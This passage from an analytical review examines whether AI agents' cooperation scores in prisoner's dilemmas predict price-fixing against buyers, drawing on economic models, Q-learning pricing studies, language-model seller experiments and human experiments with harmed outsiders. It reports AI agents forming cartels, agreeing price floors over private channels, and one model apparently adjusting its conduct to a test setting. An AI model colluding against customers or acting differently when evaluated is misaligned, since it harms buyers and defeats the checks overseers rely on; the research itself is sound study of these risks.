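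Dislike of inequality can also make an agent cooperate with its partner without sparing outsiders. When an agent defects on a cooperator, it gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. If each point of that lead bothers it as much as losing 0.4 points, it would be just as happy with 3 points each. Whether it spares an outsider depends on whom it compares itself with. Two cartel members with equal profits see no inequality if they compare themselves only with each other, even though both have gained at the buyers' expense.

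Reciprocity gives an agent no reason to spare a bystander, who has done nothing for it. Much of the cooperation by the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks like reciprocity. Affonso found that it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. It also cooperated in last rounds, which suggests that it wasn't reciprocating only for future gain, but reciprocating for its own sake doesn't help a third party either. The terms "fairness" and "mutual benefit" also appeared two to three times as often in the written reasoning of Anthropic's models as in that of other developers' models. That could reflect a wide concern for others, or only for the two players.

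If an agent cooperates because it expects future gain, that motive protects only outsiders who can retaliate or withhold something later. If it cooperates because it follows a rule, whether it spares outsiders depends on the rule. An agent that always helps its partner and an agent that never fixes prices may both cooperate in the dilemma, but only the second will refuse to join a cartel.

### Homo moralis and the price of a drink

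The remaining motive is universalising, which means asking "what if everyone did this?" In its best-known mathematical version, universalising sellers charge more than selfish ones, even though the motive sounds like the surest protection for outsiders.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who is torn between self-interest and doing what would be best if the other player did the same. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. The player's utility is

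$$u(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the payoff against the other player's actual move, and the second is the payoff if the other player copied *x*. At κ = 0 the player is selfish. At κ = 1 it ignores what the other player is really doing and picks the move that would be best if both made it.

Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours such preferences when individuals tend to meet others like themselves. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to their central result and a way to repair it. The dispute is about where the preferences come from, so it doesn't affect what they imply for prices.

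Morality of this kind raises the cooperation score in the dilemma. In Alger and Weibull's solution for a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player always defects if κ is at most 1/4, cooperates with probability 2/3 if κ is 1/2, and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3.

Now give the same preferences to the two drink sellers. Each drink costs 1 to supply. If both sellers charge *p*, each attracts a share *q* of the potential buyers and makes a profit of (*p* − 1)*q* per potential buyer. The demand formula implies two effects of a small price rise, per unit of increase:

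- When a seller raises its own price, its profit changes by *q* − 4(*p* − 1)*q*(1 − *q*). It earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales.
- When the rival raises its price, the seller's profit grows by 4(*p* − 1)*q*², because some of the rival's buyers switch.

A selfish seller stops raising its price when the first effect reaches zero. A homo moralis also counts the second effect, with weight κ, because it imagines the rival making the same increase. Its condition is therefore

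$$q-4(p-1)q(1-q)+4\kappa(p-1)q^2=0$$

Dividing by *q* and rearranging gives

$$p=1+\frac{0.25}{1-(1+\kappa)\,q}$$

With κ = 0 this gives the competitive price of 1.47, and with κ = 1 the monopoly price of 1.93. With equal weights on self-interest and universalising (κ = 1/2), the price is 1.71. At that price, *e*^((2 − 1.71)/0.25) = 3.19, so *q* = 3.19/(3.19 + 3.19 + 1) = 0.432. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.25/(1 − 0.648) = 1.71, which matches.

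At that price each seller earns about 307 instead of 223, for a collusion index of 0.73. Together the sellers gain about 168 and the buyers lose about 216. The sellers reach this outcome in a single round, without the patience and threat of punishment that a selfish cartel needs, because each one refrains from undercutting on principle.

Altruism towards the rival has the same effect. Alger and Weibull show that an altruist who weights the other player's payoff by κ satisfies the same condition when both players choose the same move. A seller that gives its rival's profit half the weight of its own would also charge 1.71.

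Another formal version of universalising leads to an even higher price. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of theories of motivation, describes John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which no player would want everyone to scale their contributions up or down by the same factor. If the two sellers apply this test to their prices, they settle only at the monopoly price.

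### Universalising over the buyers

The result depends on whom the seller imagines copying its choice. In the calculation above, the seller considers what would happen if both sellers charged the same price, but not what would happen if it were the buyer. Alger and Weibull's framework can include the second case. For games with unequal roles, they assume that a player is equally likely to end up in either role and chooses a strategy for both. In their example of a rich and a poor player, a fully moral player who turns out to be rich gives away half the difference in wealth.

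Sellers and buyers need a version for more than two players. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) provides one, in which a player imagines that each of the others independently adopts its strategy with probability κ. Suppose that everyone in the drinks market has the same chance of being any of the sellers or buyers. A small price rise takes that amount from each customer who still buys, so the condition gains a term of −κ*q*, and the price becomes

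$$p=1+\frac{0.25\,(1-\kappa)}{1-(1+\kappa)\,q}$$

At κ = 1/2 this gives a price of 1.44, slightly below the competitive price. At κ = 1 the sellers charge 1, their cost per drink. An altruist again charges the same prices if it gives the rival's profit and the buyers' surplus the same weight κ.

| Degree of morality κ | Cooperation in one round of the dilemma | Price if only sellers count | Price if buyers count too |
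|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1.83 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.93 | 1.00 |

A seller that doesn't take buyers into account and one that does get the same cooperation score at every κ, but their market prices move in opposite directions as κ rises. The theory could be tested with the setup in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which fine-tunes agents on moral preferences and places them in a duopoly with the same two reference prices.

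Imagining both sides of a deal doesn't always keep prices down. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025), traders choose both a price to propose and a threshold for accepting the other's proposal. A fully moral trader is satisfied with any price it would accept itself, however high. If a price only moves money from one trader to another, someone who might be on either side has no reason to prefer a low one. In the drinks market, a high price also drives away people who value a drink at more than it costs to supply, and the fully moral price falls to 1 because of this loss.

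Real sellers also know that they are sellers. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reports an experiment on selfish decisions in trade, in which some people chose before learning their role and others chose after. In theory, a Kantian concern should lead to different decisions in these two cases. An agent deployed to sell drinks already knows its role, so it may not readily apply the version of universalising that protects buyers.

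### Whether the concern is impartial

A high score is good news, then, only if the concern behind it is impartial, covering buyers and bystanders on roughly the same terms as the partner. The obvious objection is that no two-player game can show this, whatever its payoffs or number of rounds, because only the two players can lose.

Defenders of this view can reply that a score on these tests can be useful without proving that an agent is impartial. The partner is usually an anonymous stranger, who has no more claim on the agent than a customer does. An agent that is kind to one stranger is probably kind to others, and in Mosleh and colleagues' study, the more generous workers identified more with people outside their own team.

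This is a reasonable guess about strangers in general, but a cartel partner gains from what hurts the buyers, so the agent has to choose between them. Alger and Weibull's own theory suggests that it might side with its partner. When players can recognise one another's groups, the theory predicts some morality within a group and none between groups. For instance, if a new moral outlook typically spreads to 40 members of a group of 100, the predicted κ is 39/99, or about 0.39, towards fellow members and zero towards everyone else. Training a language model is not evolution, so the prediction may not carry over, but it does show that a principled cooperator can be entirely indifferent to outsiders.

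The defenders' reply also works only if impartial cooperators are common enough. A high score in a one-round dilemma rules out selfish agents, who would have charged the competitive price. The remaining agents include some who would charge less than that and some who would charge more. If sellers are paired with their own kind and all have a κ of 1/2, about 86% of the pairs would have to be impartial for the average price to be no higher than 1.47. If they all have a κ of 1, about 49% would be enough. The cooperation score doesn't show what the actual share is.

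## The view that collusion needs no cooperative disposition

On the third view, the share of cooperative agents that are impartial hardly matters, because sellers that care about nobody can also overcharge buyers. Some pricing programs track only their own profits and have no sense of loyalty, fairness or morality towards rivals, yet in many experiments they have settled on prices well above the competitive level. If profit-seeking is enough, people forecasting collusion can mostly ignore the cooperation score.

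### How a Q-learning seller sets prices

Much of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests two Q-learning sellers in the same market used for the two drink sellers, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

Each seller could charge any of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its memory held only the two prices from the previous round, which allowed 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and price, the seller stored an estimate of the profit it would earn from then on, so its strategy was a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. It had no information about the demand formula, and it treated the rival's last price like any other fact about the market.

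Each round has four steps:

1. The seller finds the row of the table for the last round's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, to learn about prices it has neglected.
3. It collects its profit and sees what the rival charged, which puts it in a new situation.
4. It revises the one estimate it has just used and leaves the rest of the table alone.

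The revision follows this rule:

$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

*Q*(*s*, *p*) is the estimate for charging price *p* in situation *s*, π is the round's profit, and *s*′ is the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.70 in the last round, and the estimate for charging 1.70 again is 5,000. Both charge 1.70 again and earn 304 each. The situation is unchanged and 5,000 is still the best estimate in the row, so the term in brackets is 304 + 0.95 × 5,000 = 5,054. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5,000 + 0.15 × 5,054, or about 5,008. If both sellers kept this up, the estimate would approach 304/0.05 = 6,080, the true value of charging 1.70 forever.

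At first the sellers chose almost every price at random. In the main setting, the chance of a random choice fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Sessions typically lasted between 400,000 and several million rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 of them for each setting.

The average collusion index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. High prices depended on patience and memory, as the theory of reciprocal punishment predicts. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, slightly below the grim-trigger threshold for this market, the index fell to 0.16. Sellers with no memory of past prices also charged close to the competitive price.

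### The response to a forced price cut

To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small.

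The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the seller that made it 3 to 4% of its discounted profits. After a small cut, both sellers set prices below the reduced price in the next round. The researchers argue that a seller punishing a rival would do this, but a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not.

No one had programmed the sellers to punish or to collude. Each was a table of profit estimates revised by a fixed rule, yet together they earned most of a cartel's profit. This is the central result for the third view, but it could also support the first. If the sellers learned to punish undercutting, they behave like reciprocators and might well score high on cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment favours the third view more clearly if prices stayed high for some other reason.

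### Learned punishment or failed learning

The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes got high prices from Q-learning sellers that had no memory, and from sellers that cared only about the current round. Neither kind can be keeping prices high for fear of retaliation. In the 2023 paper *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, Calvano and colleagues call this collusion spurious, because the sellers fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. They call collusion genuine only if rewards and punishments sustain it.

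They trace the difference to how sellers explore. In Asker and colleagues' method, sellers start with far too high an estimate of what each price will earn. A seller tries a price, earns less than it estimated, lowers that estimate and tries another price. It can stop trying new prices before it has compared them properly. Calvano and colleagues tested both methods with identical goods that cost 1 to supply and for which buyers would pay up to 2. Sellers without memory ended up charging well above cost when their estimates started too high, but almost always charged 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random. Patient sellers with memory earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit even with random exploration, and the researchers consider this genuine collusion.

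Failed learning can also produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma itself. The follow-up describes work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learners with no memory played the dilemma repeatedly. They should have learned to defect, but with little random exploration they alternated between cooperating and defecting. Each learner updated only its estimate for the move it had just made, and the estimate for defection changed faster than the one for cooperation. Such learners would have a positive cooperation rate even though they could not remember their partner's earlier moves.

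The newest tests cast doubt on the genuine kind as well. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the original market, stopped all learning, and examined the finished tables. A forced price cut had the effect that Calvano and colleagues had reported, but a forced price rise had much the same effect. When one seller jumped to the monopoly price, the other cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same resting prices or the same cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned there after any disturbance.

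A response to price rises does not rule out punishment, since even grim trigger reacts to a rise. The 2023 follow-up makes this point, though it calls it puzzling that sellers would learn such a response by trial and error. The profits from undercutting are harder to reconcile with punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-round cut loses money in 92% of pairs. Yet a seller with access to its rival's table could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by planning a whole sequence of prices. In five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%. The sellers missed these gains because they never tried the sequence that would have earned them.

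The researchers also gave the sellers new partners. The average index measured by prices was 0.67 when sellers were with the partner they had trained with (about 0.87 measured by profits) and 0.13 when they were with a seller from another pair. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in the index measured by profits, from 0.85 to about 0.20, although their sellers kept learning and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

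In another test, the new partner played grim trigger, starting with the cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained sellers undercut it and set off a permanent price war. Most of them would have scored as poor cooperators in a test with this partner, even though they and the partner they knew were overcharging buyers.

The sellers deter the simplest kind of undercutting, and the effects of patience and memory suggest that retaliation plays some part in what they learn. But they have not learned a general skill of reciprocating that carries over from one partner to the next, let alone from a dilemma to a market. This fits the third view better than the first, though buyers pay the same high price either way.

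### High prices without threats

Sellers can also reach high prices without punishing anyone and without learning badly. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller commits to a pricing algorithm and a second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second seller may ignore the first seller's prices altogether, in which case it cannot threaten to respond to them.

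A numerical case shows how this keeps prices up. Suppose the two goods are identical and cost nothing to supply, and the buyer will pay up to $1 and chooses the cheaper seller. The second seller draws a random price between 37 cents and $1 in every round, and the chance that it draws at least *p* is

$$\frac{1}{e\,p}\approx\frac{0.37}{p}$$

The first seller expects to earn about 37 cents per round whatever it charges, because raising its price proportionally lowers its chance of making the sale. If the second seller tilts its random price draws slightly towards high prices, the first will learn to charge almost $1. The second then makes 63% of the sales at an average of 58 cents, and the first makes the other 37% at almost $1. Each earns about 37 cents per round. The buyer pays 74 cents on average, although competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

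Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing randomly, each seller receives some fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue. In their numerical results, the average price is at least 74% of the monopoly price. They also show that, for a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, neither seller could gain by switching algorithms. Each seller competently pursues its own revenue, and neither shows anything that a cooperation test is meant to measure.

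Commitment matters here because the second seller can rely on the first to keep using its algorithm. The timing of price changes and what sellers can see also matter. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had two Q-learning sellers change their prices at random times. They kept the learning rule the same but varied how often the sellers changed prices together and what they could see. Sellers without memory stopped colluding when they rarely moved together. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their last change also needed to move together often to collude. Sellers that could see the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing.

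But profit-seeking does not always lead to high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning algorithms against themselves and one another in a market for identical goods. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Q-learning was not one of the seven, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that real sellers use it widely. So profit-seeking is enough to produce high prices only with some learning rules in some markets. The outcome still depends on details of the algorithm and the market.

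### Language models told to make money

A language model has more to draw on in a market than a table of profits. Its training included text about cartels, price wars and antitrust law, and also shaped how it treats people. The third view covers language models only if an instruction to make money is enough to make them collude too.

Several experiments suggest that collusion often needs no cooperative disposition. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical models run two firms that could each make two products. The firms chose quantities, could not communicate, and had to maximise long-run profit. Each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and each had a different cheaper product. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm stopped making its more expensive product, leaving that market to the other. Consumer surplus ended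 at about 73% of its competitive level, compared with the 67% expected if each firm had been a perfect monopolist in its cheaper product. Some specialisation is efficient when costs differ, but the firms still divided the products in a run where the costs were 49 and 50.

Anthropic's pricing game also supports this view. Agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by round three, and agents without one matched prices to the penny. All the agents paid the same wholesale price. In round one, an agent with the private channel wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niche. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma could also communicate, yet they all defected at the same time.

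This contrast seems to match what the third view predicts, since agents from one company failed to cooperate in the standard test yet easily formed a cartel. But Anthropic does not say whether the same model played both games, and it does not report the payoffs or the number of rounds in the dilemma. If the agents knew which round was the last, they might have cooperated until just before the end. Agents that all cooperate for eight rounds out of ten and then defect have a cooperation rate of 80%, which would be among the higher scores for a language model.

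The penny-matching is also hard to interpret without knowing the price level, because competitive sellers with identical costs charge identical prices too. The match therefore does not show how much buyers lost. Anthropic describes the conduct as collusion but does not report the profits needed to calculate an index.

Anthropic attributes both results to the fact that copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Similar agents could match prices and defect in unison for the same reason, without being cooperative or uncooperative. The two results therefore show that good performance in a repeated dilemma is probably not necessary for price-fixing, but they do not show how dilemma performance and price-fixing are related across models.

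How a firm deploys its model can matter as much as the instruction. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models as sellers. In one, the model saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a price in every round. Pairs of these sellers kept prices high even when their goods were identical. In the other, the model saw a summary of its own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities that a program used to draw the prices. Pairs of these sellers moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differed in several respects, so it is unclear which difference caused the result. But a cooperation score is a property of the model, so it would be the same in both set-ups.

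### Four models in one market

If prices depended only on the instruction to make money, different models with that instruction would charge similar prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee instructed each seller to maximise its cumulative profit over the long run, without mentioning undercutting or coordination. The sellers could not communicate, but they saw all prices from the last 20 rounds.

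Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models. When all four sellers used the same model, the results over the last 50 rounds were as follows.

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Average opening price | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 2.50 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 2.74 | 14 of 20 |
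| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 1.87 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT sellers have the lowest index and the highest prices. In 14 of their 20 markets, prices rose so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left and the sellers lost profit. On average, these buyers were slightly worse off than they would have been under a perfect cartel. Four Gemini markets had a similar problem because all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00. In their notes, those sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

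Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, while two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached only 0.33. With one seller of each kind, the index was 0.02. Lee attributes these differences to how prices fall at the start. Gemini opened highest and stopped cutting while its price was still high, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher level. No effect of pairing two models is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one figure.

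The model that led prices upwards did not profit most. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That 6-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

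Gemini sellers mostly tolerated being undercut. After the first 30 rounds, they lowered their own price in the round after a new undercut only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude sellers and 31% for DeepSeek sellers. Gemini and Claude, the two most collusive models, were thus the least likely to retaliate. Calculating players need the threat of punishment to sustain a cartel, but these sellers kept prices high largely by not changing them.

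### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

Proponents of the third view also argue that the prisoner's dilemma might not measure cooperativeness, even if cooperativeness did affect collusion. For this reason, some cooperative AI researchers have argued that running more prisoner's dilemmas on language models is unlikely to be useful.

Their first concern is that a score partly reflects the wording of one prompt. Han and colleagues showed, by rescaling payoffs, that models react strongly to details that make no difference to the game.

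Models' training text also contains many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, along with the standard advice on how to play it. Renaming the moves, as Affonso did, makes the game harder to recognize but leaves its familiar payoffs unchanged. A model that can explain the case for tit-for-tat may have learned no similar advice for setting delivery charges or dividing up repair work.

A third problem is that cooperation can be a mistake. A researcher who concludes that an agent gave up points for its partner has to assume that the agent was trying to get points and understood how. An agent that pursues its goal poorly may cooperate because it missed the gain from defecting, and a later version that pursues goals better might stop cooperating. The GPT sellers in Lee's market experiment are an example of weak goal pursuit, since their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay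 near the other sellers' prices. This problem matters less for the strongest current models, which pursue goals over long tasks, but many cooperation scores come from weaker models.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. A table of payoffs with two arbitrarily named options looks nothing like the work people give to agents. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently took its setting into account when it colluded in Vending-Bench.

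More realistic games don't solve all of these problems, because a complicated game also tests how well an agent reasons, which is hard to separate from how cooperative it is. The critics suggest breaking cooperativeness into narrower properties, such as how much weight an agent gives to others' payoffs, how patient it is, whether it keeps commitments, and whether it treats some partners better than others. Researchers would measure each property across many tasks and separately study how it affects interactions between agents. They would then use simulated dilemmas and markets to check predictions.

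This criticism weakens the second view as much as the first, since a score that means little cannot reassure anyone either. It also applies to much of the evidence for the third view. Lee's pricing game is standard in economics, its prompt is short and artificial, and other research has shown that small changes in wording shift prices. If framing makes a dilemma score unreliable, it also makes a single collusion index unreliable. The critics' proposal also assumes that agents have lasting properties that help predict how they interact. The critics object to measuring these properties with one crude game, which is a weaker claim than saying that dispositions don't matter.

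### What profit-seeking leaves undecided

Q-learning agents can collude without a cooperative disposition. In agents that have one, the disposition could still affect how soon they collude, how long they keep it up, and whether they do it when nobody has asked them to put profit first.

Language models' speed in coordinating prices is one reason to think their disposition could matter. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, while Lee's Claude sellers settled on a common price within 10 to 15 rounds and Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors by the third round. Language models evidently begin with expectations about how sellers behave, and those expectations could differ between a cooperative model and a competitive one.

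Stability also varied by model in Lee's markets. Of the 120 markets without GPT sellers, 102 settled, compared with 11 of the 100 that included them. All the sellers had the same instruction, so something about the models must explain both this difference and the range of the index from −0.15 to 0.79.

Lee's explanation does not require the models to be cooperative. It relies on each model's opening price and on when the model stops adjusting it, and a habit of leaving prices alone could come from caution or inertia. Still, GPT-5 nano, the only model that never sustained a stable price with copies of itself, also had the lowest cooperation rate in Affonso's test. But this is a single model, run with different settings in the two experiments, and its failure to collude did not help its buyers, who paid more than the Claude sellers' customers.

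The strongest case for dispositions concerns agents with other instructions. Every seller in these experiments was supposed to maximise profit, and that instruction may hide differences that would appear without it. A firm might instead ask its agent to keep customers happy, or forbid it to coordinate with competitors. If the agent colluded anyway, an instruction to put profit first could not be the reason. A measure of how readily it sides with other agents might then predict collusion better than it does when every agent is told to maximise profit.

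## Do cooperative people harm outsiders?

A two-player game can't show whether a cooperative player would spare an outsider, so economists and psychologists have had people play games in which the players' cooperation costs an outsider money. In a single round, many people who would otherwise cooperate choose not to when an outsider would lose money. In longer games, people may end up cooperating even more at an outsider's expense.

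### A bystander in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) added a passive outsider to a prisoner's dilemma. They found that harm to the outsider significantly reduced the insiders' conditional cooperation, which is their willingness to cooperate if they expect their partner to do the same. Zhurakhovska's doctoral dissertation, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas* (2014), describes sessions that the two researchers ran at the University of Bonn in February 2014.

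Each insider received €5 if both cooperated and €2.45 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received €10 and the cooperator nothing. The outsider lost a fixed amount whenever at least one insider cooperated. This rule imitates a market in which a firm slightly undercuts a cartel and takes all the customers, who still pay almost the cartel price. The researchers used neutral labels for the moves because people know that price-fixing is illegal and might have reacted to the law instead of the harm.

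The experiment had 258 participants, of whom 188 were insiders. Each insider played either with one level of harm to an outsider or without an outsider. Those who had played with an outsider then played a second game with a new partner, before learning the result of the first. In this version, the outsider lost money only if both insiders cooperated.

| Outsider's loss | Cooperation when one cooperator causes the loss | Cooperation when it takes two |
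|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 50% | |
| €0.30 | 35% | 21% |
| €2.10 | 20% | 23% |
| €4.80 | 12.5% | 4% |

With about 48 insiders per condition, the drop from 50% to 35% could be chance. All the other drops are statistically significant. If harm never turns a defector into a cooperator, then a loss of €4.80 stopped three quarters of the people who would have cooperated without an outsider.

Some insiders may have stopped cooperating because they expected their partner to stop, not for the outsider's sake. The researchers therefore paid insiders to guess how many others had cooperated. Among people with the same expectations, the largest harm still lowered cooperation by 32 percentage points, compared with 37.5 before this adjustment. But expectations mattered a great deal. Harm alone explained 10% of the variation in choices, while harm and expectations together explained 43%.

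The insiders were not simply maximising everyone's combined payoff. At the highest level of harm, mutual cooperation gave the three people 5 + 5 − 4.80 = €5.20 in total, and mutual defection gave them €4.90, so someone who cared only about the total would have preferred mutual cooperation. Engel and Zhurakhovska also rule out reciprocity and dislike of inequality. They conclude that only guilt aversion fits, with guilt strongest when insiders gain at the outsider's expense. This supports the view that prosocial agents spare outsiders, since insiders protected the outsider even though the outsider would have lost slightly less than they stood to gain.

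An earlier draft of the article reached the opposite conclusion. Engel and Zhurakhovska issued it in January 2012 as a working paper titled *Harm on an Innocent Outsider as a Lubricant of Cooperation*. In August 2014 they revised it under the same series number as *Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities*, with the published article's title and finding. The 2012 version is a superseded draft and should not count as a rival study. However, the article's data probably came from the Bonn sessions, which took place in 2014, after the first draft. The same researchers therefore seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from two sets of data, which makes a replication by someone else especially valuable.

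The Bonn design also can't separate the effect of having an outsider watch from the effect of putting that outsider's money at risk, because the comparison group had no third person.

### Guilt-prone people and patient individualists

In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2022) ran an online experiment with students in Düsseldorf and kept data from 382 of them. Two players each chose a high or a low price, while a third person made no choice. Including a starting sum of €6, each player received €14 if both chose the high price and €10 if both chose the low one. If they chose differently, the player with the low price received €16 and the other €8. The experiment had a harmful and a harmless version, and the third person started with €6 in both. In the harmful version, the third person lost €3 if both players chose the high price. In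 the harmless version, the third person always kept the €6.

Cooperation fell from 52% in the harmless version to 38% in the harmful one. When the players then met a new partner and learned that person's age, gender and number of semesters at university, cooperation was 47% in the harmless version and 30% in the harmful one. The Bonn result therefore holds in a fairer comparison, although the effect is smaller than it was for similar losses in Bonn. Here too, mutual cooperation raised the combined payoff, by €5, and some people still refused it.

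Haucap and colleagues also measured the players' traits, which makes this the most useful experiment for predicting who will harm an outsider. Players chose among lotteries, which measured their risk tolerance, and divided money between themselves and a stranger, a standard test of how prosocial a person is. They also answered questions about patience, trust, and how guilty or ashamed they would feel in nine everyday situations. The researchers then combined measures that were correlated.

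In the harmful version, players were about 8 percentage points less likely to cooperate for each additional point on the combined scale for guilt and shame, but in the harmless version the scale had no detectable relation to cooperation. A cooperation score from an ordinary dilemma would therefore not have reflected this trait, which helped predict who would protect the third person.

The relation came mainly from women. Among women who scored below the median on guilt and shame, 52% cooperated at the third person's expense, compared with 22% of the other women. Among men, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, 32% of women and 46% of men cooperated in the harmful version, while the two groups cooperated about equally often in the harmless one. Haucap and colleagues registered their prediction about gender before collecting the data, but derived the combined scales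 from the data, so the result on guilt needs confirmation more than the one on gender.

A second scale combined patience with individualism, the tendency to keep money instead of sharing it. Each additional point on the scale made harmful cooperation about 5 percentage points more likely overall, and 11 percentage points more likely among men. This result is odd, though it fits the stereotype of the calculating cartel member. The players knew of no future rounds with the same partner, so patience could not earn them more. A player who cared only about money should have chosen the low price, which earned €2 more whatever the partner did. Perhaps these men compared €14 each with €10 each and ignored the third person. Because the scale combines patience and individualism, we can't tell which one explains the result.

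Players' guesses about whether their partner would cooperate predicted their own cooperation better than any trait did. In the harmful version, people who expected their partner to cooperate were about 42 percentage points more likely to cooperate themselves. They stated their guesses after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have changed their guess to match their choice. Even so, it would be hard to predict harmful cooperation from character without knowing what people expect of one another.

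### When collusion grows with experience

Cartels and most dealings in which AI agents could collude last for more than one round. In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) had 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each earned 40 units in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. When a pairing ended, everyone got a new partner, and this happened at least 31 times in each session.

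Half the students played this game unchanged. For the other half, each defection also sent 25 units to the university's student organisation. Two cooperators therefore earned 30 units more between them than two defectors, but the organisation received 50 units less. As in the drinks market, the harm was greater than the insiders' gain.

Some concern for the organisation should make cooperation harder to sustain. Let *w* be the value a player puts on a unit for the organisation, relative to a unit of the player's own. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 50 + 25*w*, and mutual defection is worth 25 + 50*w*, because both players contribute. With these values, the grim-trigger condition from the first view becomes

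$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{(50+25w)-40}{(50+25w)-(25+50w)}=\frac{10+25w}{25-25w}$$

For a selfish player, with *w* = 0, the threshold is 0.4. The chance of another round was 0.75, so selfish players could easily keep cooperating. The threshold rises to 0.75 at *w* = 0.2, so players who value the organisation's money at more than a fifth of their own cannot sustain cooperation this way.

At first the students behaved as though some of them had such concerns. Later they did not.

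| Rounds | Cooperation without the organisation | Cooperation at its expense |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first pairing | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds of the first pairing | 44% | 23% |
| All rounds of all pairings | 37% | 48% |

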